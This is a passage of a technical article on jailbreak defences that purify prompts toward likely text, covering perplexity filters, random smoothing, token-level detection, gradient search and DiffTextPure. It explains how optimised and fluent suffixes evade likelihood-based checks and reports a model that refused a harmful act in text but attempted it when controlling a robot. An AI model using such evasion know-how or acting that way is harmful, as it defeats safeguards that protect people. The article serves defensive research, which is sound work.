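# Purifying prompts: defences that move a language model's input back toward likely text

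## Why unlikely prompts can defeat safety training, and what purification tries to do

Purification protects a language model from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make the model comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. Software edits the prompt before the model answers it, removing the adversarial content and keeping the user's request. Many jailbreaks contain text that no person would write, such as runs of word fragments and stray punctuation put together by a computer search. Purification tries to turn such a prompt back into something a person might have typed. Some defences edit the words, while others adjust only the numbers that represent those words inside the model.

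The target model is the model that the defence protects. Researchers usually report two measures for it. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge, which may be a person or another model. Utility is how well the defended model still serves legitimate requests, in answer quality, unnecessary refusals and delay. Both measures are needed because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but fails to serve legitimate requests.

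### How a language model scores text

A language model reads text as tokens: whole words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. Normally the model uses these probabilities to write. They also give a score for text that somebody else wrote. Take the probability the model assigned to each token that in fact came next, take the logarithms, and add them up. The sum is the log-likelihood of the text:

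log p(x) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Each extra token makes this sum smaller, so long texts score worse than short ones even when they are perfectly ordinary. Perplexity corrects for length. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, where t is the number of tokens:

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/t) · log p(x) )

A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at each step.

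Suppose a request has ten tokens, each with probability 1/10. In base-10 logarithms, each token contributes −1, so the average is −1 and the perplexity is 10. If an attacker appends twenty tokens of gibberish, each with probability 1/10,000, those tokens contribute −4 each. The total becomes −90 over thirty tokens, so the average is −3 and the perplexity is 10³, or 1,000. Deleting the gibberish returns the perplexity to 10. Averaging can hide the same gibberish in a longer prompt. Appending it to a 500-token prompt whose tokens each have probability 1/10 raises the perplexity only from 10 to about 13.

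### What refusal training covers

A model gets most of its abilities from pretraining on an enormous range of text. Developers then train it on human preferences and feedback from other models to refuse certain categories of request. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two ways this safety training fails. The first is mismatched generalisation, which occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can understand some inputs that it never learned to refuse. The second is competing objectives, where a prompt makes refusal conflict with the model's training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly.

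Mismatched generalisation is the principle that bears most directly on unlikely prompts. Wei and colleagues illustrated it with requests written in a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Large models learn the encoding in pretraining, but safety training probably includes almost nothing like it. The team tested a range of attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and most of the harmful requests were ones that both models refused in plain form. Attacks built on the two principles succeeded on more than 96% of the requests. Those models are long out of date, and the explanation is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as the prominent explanation but notes that nobody understands the failures well.

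Later work gives the hypothesis some support. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained a model to answer harmful prompts with a stock refusal and, for comparison, with an unrelated stock sentence. The model learned both equally readily, in roughly 100 training steps, and also gave them on held-out harmful prompts. Training on answers written for each individual prompt did not produce a fixed output. A model can evidently learn to give a stock refusal without learning much about why the request is harmful. But the held-out prompts were of the same kind as the training prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would respond to other kinds.

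*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which seven frontier models were given the same hazardous tasks in text and through a robot. The models refused 73% of the text requests, but only between 18% and 25% when they controlled the robot. Part of the drop came from models failing to recognise an object or foresee an explosion. But GPT-5.6 Sol refused to stab a baby doll in every text sample, then attempted it in every simulated trial when given the same list of objects. The wording was not strange, yet the model's refusal did not carry over to the new setting.

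Better training can narrow such gaps. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged training schedule helped most on topics with the fewest training examples. Malware and cyberattacks made up only 2.1% of the training prompts, and the rate of harmful responses on them fell from 24.2% to 3.8%.

### Attack families and what the attacker knows

An attack family is a group of attacks that work the same way, and four families matter here. Optimised (or adversarial) suffixes are strings, often gibberish, that an automated search finds and adds to a request to make the model comply. Fluent attacks use ordinary language, such as role-play, persuasion or a rewritten request. Encodings put the request into a cipher or another notation the model can decode. Multi-turn attacks start from innocuous topics and approach the harmful one over several messages. *Generalization Limits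 of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) points out that each of these messages looks harmless alone. Gibberish suffixes and encoded requests are unlikely text, but fluent and multi-turn attacks mostly are not, so many fluent attacks survive purification.

An attack success rate also depends on what the attacker knew. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that inserts punctuation into prompts according to a learned rule, and distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A defence-unaware attacker prepares jailbreaks against the undefended model. A defence-aware attacker knows that something edits the prompt but not the exact rule. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against the whole defended system. Reš and colleagues ran fixed, ready-made attacks, which test the defence only against the unaware attacker, and they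 state that they claim no robustness against the adaptive one. Not every paper on prompt defences is as clear about which attacker it tested, and success rates can differ enormously between them, as they did for image purification.

### How improbable optimised suffixes are

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2, a small open model, to measure the perplexity of 1,407 attack prompts. The prompts were produced with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the search method behind the first widely studied suffixes. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. All of them scored above 200 once the paper excluded prompts that still contained the search's unchanged starting string, which did not count as real attacks. The paper also scored about 175,000 legitimate prompts from seven sources for comparison. Prompts in proper English generally scored low, but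 some legitimate prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks.

Alon and Kamfonas also trained a small classifier on perplexity and prompt length together, since suffix attacks are long and the legitimate prompts with the highest perplexity tend to be very short. On test data it caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks. It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to that of regular text.

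*Between the Bars* compared gradient-based jailbreaks with baseline prompts of very similar meaning and found that the jailbreaks were still far outside the model's usual inputs. A prompt about a crime may be a little unusual even without a suffix, but this does not explain the difference. A clustering method with no labels could also tell the model's internal activations on jailbreaks from those on the baselines, which matters for defences that work on representations. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model* (2024) found similar evidence with a much cruder method. It counted adjacent token pairs in a trillion tokens of text and found that one optimised attack on Llama 2 relied heavily on pairs that never occurred there.

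Several newer search programs look for suffixes that read naturally. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, gathered 1,012 suffix attacks from five programs, including GCG, and picked legitimate prompts whose perplexity matched that of the fluent attacks. On this set, the perplexity of the whole prompt separated attacks from legitimate prompts no better than chance. The matching guarantees that result, so it is little evidence of how well a filter would work on everyday traffic. But the matching was possible because the newer attacks overlap with legitimate prompts in perplexity.

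The model's uncertainty about the next token still tends to rise inside an optimised suffix and stay high. A detector that adds up this rise ranked an attack above a legitimate prompt 82% to 91% of the time, depending on which of six open models it ran on. Optimised suffixes therefore seem to remain abnormal in some respects, but a defence that measures only overall likelihood probably has a weaker signal than it had in 2023.

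### Block, perturb or purify

One defence against odd prompts is a perplexity filter, which blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. The filter takes little compute, but it also blocks legitimate users who write unusual text, and it has no effect on fluent attacks. In the audit *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), the perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records of such attacks.

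Another defence alters the prompt at random, in the hope of disabling the attack while leaving the request intelligible. In the *SmoothLLM* (2023) experiments on early attack suffixes, inserting random characters amounting to 10% of the suffix, or scrambling a continuous patch of that size, brought the attack success rate below 1%. As *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) describes it, the SmoothLLM defence makes several randomly altered copies of the prompt, runs the model on all of them, takes a majority vote on whether the answers amount to a jailbreak, and returns an answer that agrees with the vote. But random edits also affect the request, and *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) notes that character changes can distort an ordinary question until the model no longer understands it. The rule in *AlcaTRAz* is similar but gentler, and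 uses learned positions instead of random ones. Across 33 open models, it lowered the most common harmfulness score from 10 to 2 on a ten-point scale, while the average score on legitimate questions fell from 8.62 to 8.35.

A purifier tries to make a prompt more like ordinary text, whereas random typos and stray punctuation make it less so. If this works, the suffix disappears or becomes innocuous, the request remains recognisable, and the target model responds to that request.

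Purification therefore leaves the target model to decide what is harmful. A purifier that works perfectly on a jailbreak gives the model a clean, readable, harmful request, and the defence succeeds only if the model refuses it. Purification thus assumes that the model would refuse the same request in ordinary words. This was almost guaranteed to hold for the requests that Wei and colleagues used, because they had selected most of them for being refused. It doesn't always hold, though. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the frontier models answered 27% of the plain text requests. Several of those tasks look mundane unless one knows the danger, such as that a heated can of compressed air can explode, so the figure should not be read as a rate for openly criminal requests. The models also differed considerably. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request and GPT-6 Sol refused 76% of them, so the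 same purifier would protect some models better than others.

### From images to text

Purification comes from image classification, where tiny changes to the pixels can make a classifier mislabel a picture that looks unchanged to a person. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, found that a model of natural images gave such pictures far lower likelihood than clean ones. They proposed replacing each input with the most probable image in which no pixel had moved by more than a small amount ε. An exact search was intractable, so they adjusted one pixel value at a time. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy under the strongest attack rose from 32% to 70%. They also noticed that random noise lowers an image's likelihood without fooling the classifier much, so low likelihood alone does not cause the errors. Within months, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False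 Sense of Security* (2018) reported an adaptive attack, one that targeted purifier and classifier together. It cut the accuracy of PixelDefend with an ordinary classifier from a claimed 46% to 9%. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, then used a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images step by step. They added enough random noise to mask the attack, then had the model remove the noise. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much erases what the picture shows. Their method beat earlier defences even under adaptive attack, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, found that most of the protection disappeared once the attacker knew the random draws, and attributed most of the benefit to randomness.

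Purification is harder for text than for images. A pixel can shift by a few steps out of 256 without anyone noticing, but any change of token is visible, and replacing one word can reverse a request, so "a small distance from the original" has no obvious meaning for text. The search is also harder because gradients, which show how to adjust a number to improve a score, do not apply directly to a choice among separate tokens. Reš and colleagues used an evolutionary search for their rule for this reason. An image attack also changes each pixel only slightly, whereas a suffix can be longer than the request it accompanies, so a purifier may have to delete or rewrite most of what it receives.

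A prompt can be likely without being sensible. A purifier that maximised log-likelihood alone would favour deleting text, because the shortest text scores best. Perplexity removes that incentive but rewards repetition, which is easy to predict. In Alon and Kamfonas's data, prompts that ended in twenty exclamation marks had a perplexity below 18. A purifier therefore needs something besides likelihood to keep the prompt faithful to what the user asked.

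## Raising a prompt's likelihood with gradient steps and token search: a worked example

The most literal way to purify a prompt is to treat it as an optimisation problem and search all possible prompts for one that is likely as text and still close to what the user sent. Image researchers have built purifiers like this since PixelDefend, but no published defence appears to do it for jailbreak prompts with gradient steps. The closest method, from 2023, uses likelihood to mark the tokens that look adversarial but doesn't edit them. The objective is worth working through because published text purifiers approximate it by other means. DiffTextPure, for instance, corrupts a prompt at random and then restores it, while *MANATEE* moves the model's hidden states along a learned gradient toward those of benign prompts.

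### Likelihood minus distance

Call the incoming prompt x and a candidate replacement x′. The purifier chooses the x′ that maximises

log p(x′) − λ · d(x, x′)

Here log p(x′) is the candidate's log-likelihood under some language model, which can be the target model or a much smaller one. The distance d(x, x′) is how far the candidate has moved from the original. Because λ weights this distance, an edit is worth making only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than λ for each unit of distance it adds.

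*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) derives an objective of this form for images from Bayes' rule, assuming that an attacker corrupted a clean input. The probability of a clean input given the corrupted one is proportional to how common the clean input is, multiplied by the probability that the corruption would turn it into the corrupted one. After taking logarithms, the first factor becomes the likelihood term and the second becomes the distance term. If the corruption is Gaussian noise, the distance is the squared difference between the two images. A suffix attack looks nothing like Gaussian noise, so a good distance for text would penalise deleting a block at the end lightly and removing scattered words from the middle heavily.

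Without the distance term, x disappears from the formula, so the best prompt is the same whatever the user asked. Since log-likelihood favours short text, that prompt is empty. If a rule forces the output to have a certain length, the best prompt is a stock phrase that appears often in the model's training data.

The simplest distance is the number of edited tokens, but by that measure deleting "please" counts as much as deleting "not". Another option is the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, so the names of two drugs may be close together, and swapping them would count as a small edit. A separate model could compare the meanings of the original and edited prompts, but an attacker could then target that model too.

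Some image purifiers set a hard limit on how much they can change the input, instead of a penalty for changing it. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) searches only within a fixed radius of the input image. This makes sense when researchers assume a cap on how far the attacker can move the pixels, but they can assume little about the length of a suffix that an attacker adds to a prompt.

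### A drug name and a suffix

This example uses a harmless question, "Can I drink grapefruit juice while I take nitisinone?", and counts each word and the question mark as one token. Nine of the tokens are ordinary and have a log-probability of −2 each. The tenth, nitisinone, is the name of a rarely mentioned drug and has a log-probability of −9. The question is followed by a suffix of five gibberish tokens with a log-probability of −11 each. The arithmetic would be the same for a harmful request.

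These scores are natural logarithms. They add up to −18 − 9 − 55 = −82 over fifteen tokens. The average is about −5.47 per token, so the perplexity is e^5.47, or about 237. Deleting the suffix leaves −27 over ten tokens, for a perplexity of about 15.

A filter could easily let through the toy prompt, which has a perplexity of 237. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) measured the perplexity of 5,000 ordinary first messages to chatbots and set each model's threshold at the level that 90% of the messages fell below. The thresholds ran from 245 for Mistral-7B to 536 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the toy prompt would have passed under all four models tested. The suffix is obvious only when one looks at the tokens separately.

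Suppose the purifier can only delete tokens, pays λ for each deletion, and treats the probabilities of the remaining tokens as fixed. Each token then becomes a separate decision. Deleting one that scores −11 raises the log-likelihood by 11, which is worth doing if λ is below 11. The result depends entirely on the price:

| Price per deletion (λ) | What the purifier deletes | What the target model receives |
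|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Everything | An empty prompt |
| Between 2 and 9 | The suffix and the drug name | "Can I drink grapefruit juice while I take?" |
| Between 9 and 11 | The suffix | The original question |
| Above 11 | Nothing | The question with the suffix attached |

Even in the good range of λ, deleting only the suffix, which is the right answer, scores only slightly better than deleting the name too. At λ = 10, the untouched prompt has an objective of −82. Deleting the suffix gives −27 − 50 = −77, and deleting the name as well gives −18 − 60 = −78, one point lower.

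If the name scored −12, no penalty would work, because any penalty low enough to remove the suffix would also remove the name. A penalty between 11 and 12 would produce the worst outcome, deleting the name and keeping the suffix. Many real requests contain similarly unlikely text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can have naturally high perplexity, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues add technical documents, multilingual text and specialist jargon.

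A fluent suffix causes a different problem. Five readable tokens at −2 each would bring the total to −37 over fifteen tokens, for a perplexity of about 12, which is lower than that of the question alone. Each suffix token is exactly as likely as the ordinary words, so any penalty that removes the suffix also removes the question. A better search algorithm wouldn't help, because keeping the suffix is the best solution to the problem as posed.

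A hard limit of five deletions would give the right answer on the gibberish suffix. But on the clean question, the purifier would delete the drug name and four other words, because every deletion raises the log-likelihood and the first five carry no penalty. A penalty of 10 per deletion leaves the clean question unchanged.

The toy example ignores the fact that deleting a token changes the context for everything after it. Without the name, the question mark follows "while I take", where it's much less expected. If the question mark's score fell from −2 to −6, deleting the name would gain only 5 points instead of 9. Real likelihoods therefore partly protect words that the rest of the sentence depends on, but they give less protection to a name at the very end of a prompt or an adjective that nothing later refers to.

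### Looking at neighbouring tokens

Deleting words to make text more likely predates jailbreak defences. ONION defends against backdoors, which are trigger words that an attacker has trained a model to react to. According to *MSDT* (2022), ONION uses GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of the whole text, then computes it again with each word left out in turn. A word's suspicion score is how much the perplexity falls without it, and ONION deletes words that score above a threshold.

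In the toy prompt, leaving out one suffix token lowers the perplexity by 77 and leaving out the drug name lowers it by 53, while leaving out an ordinary word raises it by 66. A threshold of zero, the top of the range that *MSDT* gives, would therefore remove both the name and the suffix token. A threshold between 53 and 77 would separate them, but it's hard to see how anyone would know to choose it. The scores also depend on the rest of the prompt. Without the suffix, the drug name scores only about 7. On real backdoors, *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports attack success rates from 1.6% to 100% after ONION, depending on the attack, the model and the dataset.

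ONION ignores whether suspicious words are next to each other. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, built that into the objective, and theirs is the closest published text version of likelihood minus distance. Each token i gets a label cᵢ, which is 1 if the token looks adversarial and 0 if it looks like ordinary language. The method chooses the labels that minimise

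Σ [ (1 − cᵢ) · (−log pᵢ) + cᵢ · (log V + μ) ] + κ · Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ|

An ordinary token adds a penalty of −log pᵢ, its surprise under the language model. A flagged token adds log V + μ, where V is the number of printable tokens in the vocabulary and μ is an adjustable setting. The log V comes from a deliberately crude assumption that an attacker's search picks printable tokens uniformly at random. The last term adds κ whenever two neighbouring tokens have different labels.

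The penalty for flagging a token plays the same role as the penalty for deleting one. GPT-2's vocabulary size V is about 50,000 tokens, so log V is roughly 10.8. With the paper's default μ of −1, the flagging penalty is about 9.8, which would fall inside the range that works in the toy example.

The switching penalty can handle the case that no single flagging penalty could. Let the drug name score −12 again, with a penalty of 10 per flagged token and 3 per switch. Flagging the name alone gains 2 but needs two switches, one on each side, whose penalties total 6. Flagging the suffix gains 5 and needs only one switch, because the suffix runs to the end of the prompt. So only the suffix is flagged, and any switching penalty between 1 and 5 gives the same result. This depends on the question mark between the name and the suffix. If the user had left it out, the name would touch the gibberish,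 and flagging both as one run would gain 7 with a single switch, so the name would be flagged too.

With Hu and colleagues' default switching penalty of κ = 20, the toy suffix would survive, because flagging it gains far less than the penalty for one switch. They tested longer suffixes, and the gain from flagging a long run of very unlikely tokens easily outweighs the penalty. As κ grows without limit, the whole prompt has to share one label and the method becomes an ordinary perplexity filter. At κ = 0, it judges each token separately.

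An algorithm can solve this problem exactly in almost no time. It moves through the prompt from left to right, tracking the lowest objective value so far if the current token is flagged and the lowest if it isn't. It computes each new pair of values from the previous pair, then traces the best choices back from the end. One pass of the language model supplies all the probabilities. The algorithm depends on the same simplification as the toy example. It scores every token in the context of the full original prompt, including the gibberish, and never rescores the text that would remain.

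Hu and colleagues tested the method on 107 requests with optimised suffixes and 107 without. It separated the two groups perfectly with all eight language models they tried, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 2 13B. Finding the exact suffix tokens was slightly harder. With GPT-2 and the default settings, the method flagged 98% of the suffix tokens, but about one in nine flagged tokens did not belong to a suffix. A purifier that deleted every flagged token would therefore also have deleted some of the request. Tuning the settings for each model raised the share of correct flags to 99% for the small GPT-2 and 100% for Llama 2 13B, but the tuning maximised this kind of token-level score.

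The clean prompts in that test were short requests in plain English, so the perfect separation is weak evidence of how the method handles unusual legitimate text. Rewarding unbroken runs protects an isolated rare name from being flagged, but not a long formula or a web address with a random identifier, because these are also unbroken runs of unlikely tokens. Hu and colleagues also had to exempt the first token of every prompt, which the method often flagged by mistake because there was no earlier text to predict it from.

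### Searching for a better prompt

Replacing tokens is harder than only deleting them, because a fifteen-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁷⁰ possible versions of the same length. Any practical method can search only a tiny fraction of them. In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) compared several such methods on the harmless problem of recovering the text prompt behind an AI-generated picture. The same methods can be used to search for likely text.

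In **gradient ascent with projection**, the purifier looks up each token's embedding, runs the language model to compute the objective, and works backward through the network to find how a small change in each embedding would affect the objective. It moves each embedding slightly in the direction that raises the objective, then projects it by replacing it with the nearest embedding of a real token. Each round takes one forward and one backward pass, and Williams and colleagues ran 3,000 rounds per image.

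A token affects the log-likelihood both as context for later tokens and as a target the model has to predict, which complicates the gradient. Changing the token's embedding affects only its role as context. To get a gradient for its role as a target too, the purifier has to treat each position as a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, then reduce that mixture to a single token, either gradually or abruptly.

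The search usually gets stuck when a step is too small to reach another token, so the projection returns the embedding to where it started. The version that Williams and colleagues tested avoids this by keeping an unprojected copy of the embedding. It computes each gradient at the real tokens but applies the step to the copy, so small moves can add up until the copy is closer to another token. The opposite danger is that the best point in the continuous space lies between real tokens and the nearest real prompt is much worse.

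*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) adjusts a prompt's embeddings to lower the harmfulness score a moderation system gives the answer, rather than to raise the prompt's likelihood. The adjusted embeddings reliably steered the model toward safe answers, but each one was still closest to its original token. Projecting them to the nearest tokens would therefore have restored the original prompt and undone the defence. This is a good reason to consider leaving a gradient-based purifier's output as embeddings, even though people couldn't read it.

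Coordinate search uses the gradient only to rank possible token swaps by their estimated improvement to the objective. The program then draws a random batch from the best-ranked swaps, and the model scores each candidate exactly. The best candidate becomes the starting point for the next round. GCG works this way, with an attacker's objective in place of likelihood.

Likelihood is comparatively easy to optimise by swapping tokens, because a single forward pass gives the exact probability of every vocabulary token at every position. The gradient has to estimate only a swap's effect on later tokens. Scoring the candidates exactly still takes a lot of computation. With 512 candidates a round, the batch size that Williams and colleagues cite, a hundred rounds would require scoring 51,200 prompts, plus the gradient passes. A service that did this to every message would use far more computation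 to clean most prompts than to answer them.

Swaps also keep the prompt the same length, so a purifier needs deletion as a separate move. Greedily deleting one token at a time requires scoring 75 candidates in the toy example: fifteen in the first round, fourteen in the second, and so on through the sixth round, where no deletion is worth making. For a 500-token prompt with a twenty-token suffix, the same procedure requires scoring over 10,000.

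Coordinate search gets stuck when two tokens have to change together. Replacing half of an odd phrase can make the other half even less likely, so the search rejects the first step toward a good prompt. It is also unclear how much gradients help. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that random swaps did about as well as gradient-guided ones on one model, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) calls gradient-based prompt search unreliable because small changes of wording can have large, unpredictable effects. Both papers tested attacks, where the target is a model's compliance. Likelihood is probably a smoother target, but nobody seems to have measured the difference for purification.

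A purifier can instead use **beam search**, which writes the new prompt from left to right. At each input token it may copy the token, skip it or replace it, and it keeps only the few best partial prompts, perhaps five. If the software stores its intermediate results, five candidates take roughly as much computation as reading the prompt five times, plus some extra for the substitutions.

The weakness of beam search is that it drops partial prompts before scoring their endings. Language models usually split a rare name into several tokens, and the first may be very unlikely while the rest are almost certain once it is there. A beam ranked only by the score so far may drop the first token, which leaves the others very unlikely too. Williams and colleagues used a beam of five with a search program that adds each token's log-probability to its score to keep the text readable.

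**Sampling.** A sampler draws prompts at random in proportion to p(x′) · exp(−λ · d(x, x′)), so good prompts come up more often than bad ones. Langevin sampling does this in the continuous space by adding noise to each gradient step:

z ← z + η · ∇F(z) + √(2η) · noise

where z stands for the embeddings, F for the objective and η for the step size. Gibbs sampling works on the tokens directly. It picks one position, hides the token there, draws a new one according to its probability given all the others, and moves on to the next position. MaskPure, a text defence that *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes, is close to this. It hides random tokens, fills the gaps with a model trained to guess missing words, and repeats.

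The noise lets a sampler leave places where a greedy search would stop, but it also causes mistakes. In the toy example at λ = 10, the odds of deleting a suffix token are e^(11−10) to 1, a probability of about 73%. The odds are reversed for the drug name, so the sampler deletes it about 27% of the time. A sample is exactly the clean question only if all six of these decisions are correct, which happens about 15% of the time. Multiplying the objective by five before sampling raises the odds of each correct decision to about 148 to 1, but the sampler then behaves much more like an ordinary search and tends to get stuck in the same way.

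Gibbs sampling with an ordinary left-to-right model would have to score up to 50,000 candidate tokens in their full context to draw one token. A model trained to fill in missing words needs only one pass, though its predictions don't follow exactly the same distribution. Gibbs sampling can also get stuck in gibberish, because the hidden token's neighbours are gibberish too and the most likely replacement may be gibberish as well. Langevin sampling can get stuck in a different way. Hoang and colleagues point out that simplified Langevin purifiers for images search for points where the gradient is zero. Such a point may be a saddle point, which is a peak in some directions and a dip in others, or it may result from an error in the learned gradient.

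The comparison by Williams and colleagues suggests another reason for caution about gradient steps and token search. The search methods they tested were good at raising the score being optimised, which measured how well a prompt matched a picture. But prompts from an ordinary image captioner often recreated the original pictures better, so the score was a poor proxy for how well a prompt would recreate a picture. Likelihood may be a similarly poor proxy for what the user meant, in which case asking a language model to rewrite the prompt could work better than a computationally intensive search for the most probable one.

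### What gradient purification has done for images

Gradient purification has worked better on images, which don't have to be projected back to tokens. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a purifier for CLIP, a model that converts pictures and captions into vectors in a shared space. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the caption, such as "a photo of a dog", whose vector is closest to the picture's. An attack on the pixels can reduce its accuracy to zero.

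CLIPure moves an image's vector to raise its likelihood, without changing the pixels. One version estimates the likelihood with a diffusion model taken from an image generator. The other uses a much simpler substitute, treating a vector as more likely the more similar it is to the vector of the generic, unfinished caption "a photo of a." This version needs no generative model, so it runs two or three orders of magnitude faster. Both versions scale the vectors to the same length, because CLIP compares only their directions, and differences in length could make the purification fail.

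Zhang and colleagues tested the system with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, adapted to the defence. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.1%, against 71.7% for the best earlier defence. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 72.6%, with a tighter limit on how much the attacker could change each pixel.

To explain the improvement, they derived a lower bound on the risk that purification goes wrong. The bound is higher if the log-likelihood is steep and uneven around attacked inputs, and lower if attacked and clean inputs have clearly different likelihoods. On 512 ImageNet pictures, even an advanced diffusion model could barely distinguish attacked from clean pictures by the likelihood of their pixels. The separation was several orders of magnitude larger in CLIP's space. The likelihood of a prompt's words also barely separates fluent attacks from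 ordinary requests, so a text purifier might do better with the likelihood of some internal representation.

CLIPure also has an advantage over a prompt editor because its classifier reads the purified vector directly, without turning it back into a picture. A text classifier can work the same way. In *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification*, Dang and Ma (2026) learn the region that clean texts occupy in a representation space and move suspicious inputs back to it by the shortest path. They report better robustness on three datasets with no loss of accuracy on clean text. However, a classifier only needs purification to preserve the right label, while a chatbot needs it to preserve every detail that affects the answer, including the name of the drug.

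TARO works on the pixels and gets its gradients from a denoiser. Subtracting a noisy image from its ideal reconstruction and dividing by the variance of the noise gives exactly the gradient of the log-likelihood of noisy images, so removing noise moves an image toward higher likelihood. In each round, TARO makes copies of the current image with different amounts of noise and denoises each one. It starts from the coarse reconstruction, made from the noisiest copy, adds an adjustable amount of the difference between the fine and coarse reconstructions, and moves the image toward the result. This eases the trade-off that Nie and colleagues faced with a single amount of noise.

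Wesego and Rooshenas report that this method beats earlier diffusion purifiers when the attacker may change every pixel by a small capped amount. It was less effective when the limit applied to the total size of the change, which allows smoother distortions spread across the picture. The coarse reconstruction removes less of these distortions, so the method needed either extra stabilisation or a model of the traces the attack leaves.

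They also found that an incomplete attack can severely inflate the measured robustness of such a purifier. TARO runs an optimisation loop for every image, so an attacker who wants a correct gradient has to work backward through the whole loop, including the gradients inside it, and average over the random noise. An attack that leaves out part of this is effectively aimed at a different, simpler defence. Hoang and colleagues also fixed the noise in advance and gave the attacker full knowledge of it, so that their purifier's results could not depend on unpredictable noise. A text purifier that searches over tokens has no usable gradient through the search, so a failed gradient attack is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

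## DiffTextPure: corrupting a prompt and restoring its likely wording

DiffTextPure protects chatbots by damaging a prompt at random and then having a language model repair it, rather than searching for a more likely prompt. A common request usually survives because the remaining words make the missing ones easy to guess. An optimised suffix tends to stop working once a few of its tokens change, and the surrounding text doesn't indicate what they were, so the repair usually fails to restore it. The idea comes from diffusion purifiers for images, and researchers first tried a simple text version on classifiers.

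### Masking and refilling for classifiers

A text classifier gives each text a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. An attacker can often change the label by swapping a few words for near-synonyms. To undo such swaps, Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, used BERT, a model that learns to guess hidden words from the words on both sides. Their system makes several copies of the text and, in each one, either replaces random words with a mask symbol or inserts extra masks between the words. BERT fills in the masks, the classifier scores every copy, and the system averages the scores. Most copies lose some of the attacker's words, though one may keep them all.

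Li and colleagues trained a single BERT model to classify texts and fill masks at the same time. They also disturbed its word embeddings during training so that it would learn to recover from small changes.

They tested the system on IMDB film reviews with TextFooler, an attack that picks from a list of substitutes for each word. An ordinary BERT classifier labelled 94.1% of clean reviews correctly, but only 2.8% when TextFooler had 50 substitutes per word. Purification raised accuracy under attack to 51.0% and lowered accuracy on clean reviews only slightly, to 93.0%. With 12 substitutes per word, it raised accuracy under attack from 20.4% to 81.5%. The gains were smaller on AG News, a collection of news items, where purification raised accuracy against the 50-substitute attack from 19.4% to 34.9%. The news items average 40 words and the reviews 220, so each swapped word probably matters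 more in the news items, and BERT has less context for repairing it.

Gietz and Kalita (2024), in *MaskPure*, kept the copies and the masks but used separate models for filling and classifying, because they suspected that training one model for both jobs made it worse at each. MaskPure masks 30% of the tokens in each copy. The model that fills the masks has had extra training on text from the same dataset, so its words suit a news item or a film review. MaskPure then combines the classifier's results for all the copies, either by averaging the scores or by choosing the most common label. In the paper's illustration, one odd word makes the classifier mislabel a sports story, and combining the results restores the right label.

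MaskPure needs no training on attacked examples, and it also worked against an attack that misspells words. Gietz and Kalita report that its accuracy against the harder attacks was up to 25% higher than that of earlier defences. They also derive a certificate, a proof of robustness to small changes. The film-review test used only 100 reviews because longer texts took much more computation.

Voting doesn't transfer easily to a chatbot, because a system can't average five differently worded prompts the way it can average five labels. It has to pick one or answer them all. A chatbot also needs more of the original text preserved than a classifier does. These differences may help explain why there has been so little work on chatbots. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a 2026 survey of the field, lists only four diffusion-based defences. Three protect text classifiers, and the other protects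 a model that takes both images and text.

### The corruption step

DiffTextPure first appeared in a 2024 workshop paper. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the algorithm and most of the results. DiffTextPure corrupts each token in the prompt independently with probability β. There are two main ways to corrupt a token: the absorbing kernel replaces it with a mask, and the uniform kernel replaces it with a different token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. The toy question from the previous section might become "Can I drink [mask] juice while [mask] take nitisinone?" with masks, or "Can I drink planet juice while ;; take nitisinone?" with random tokens.

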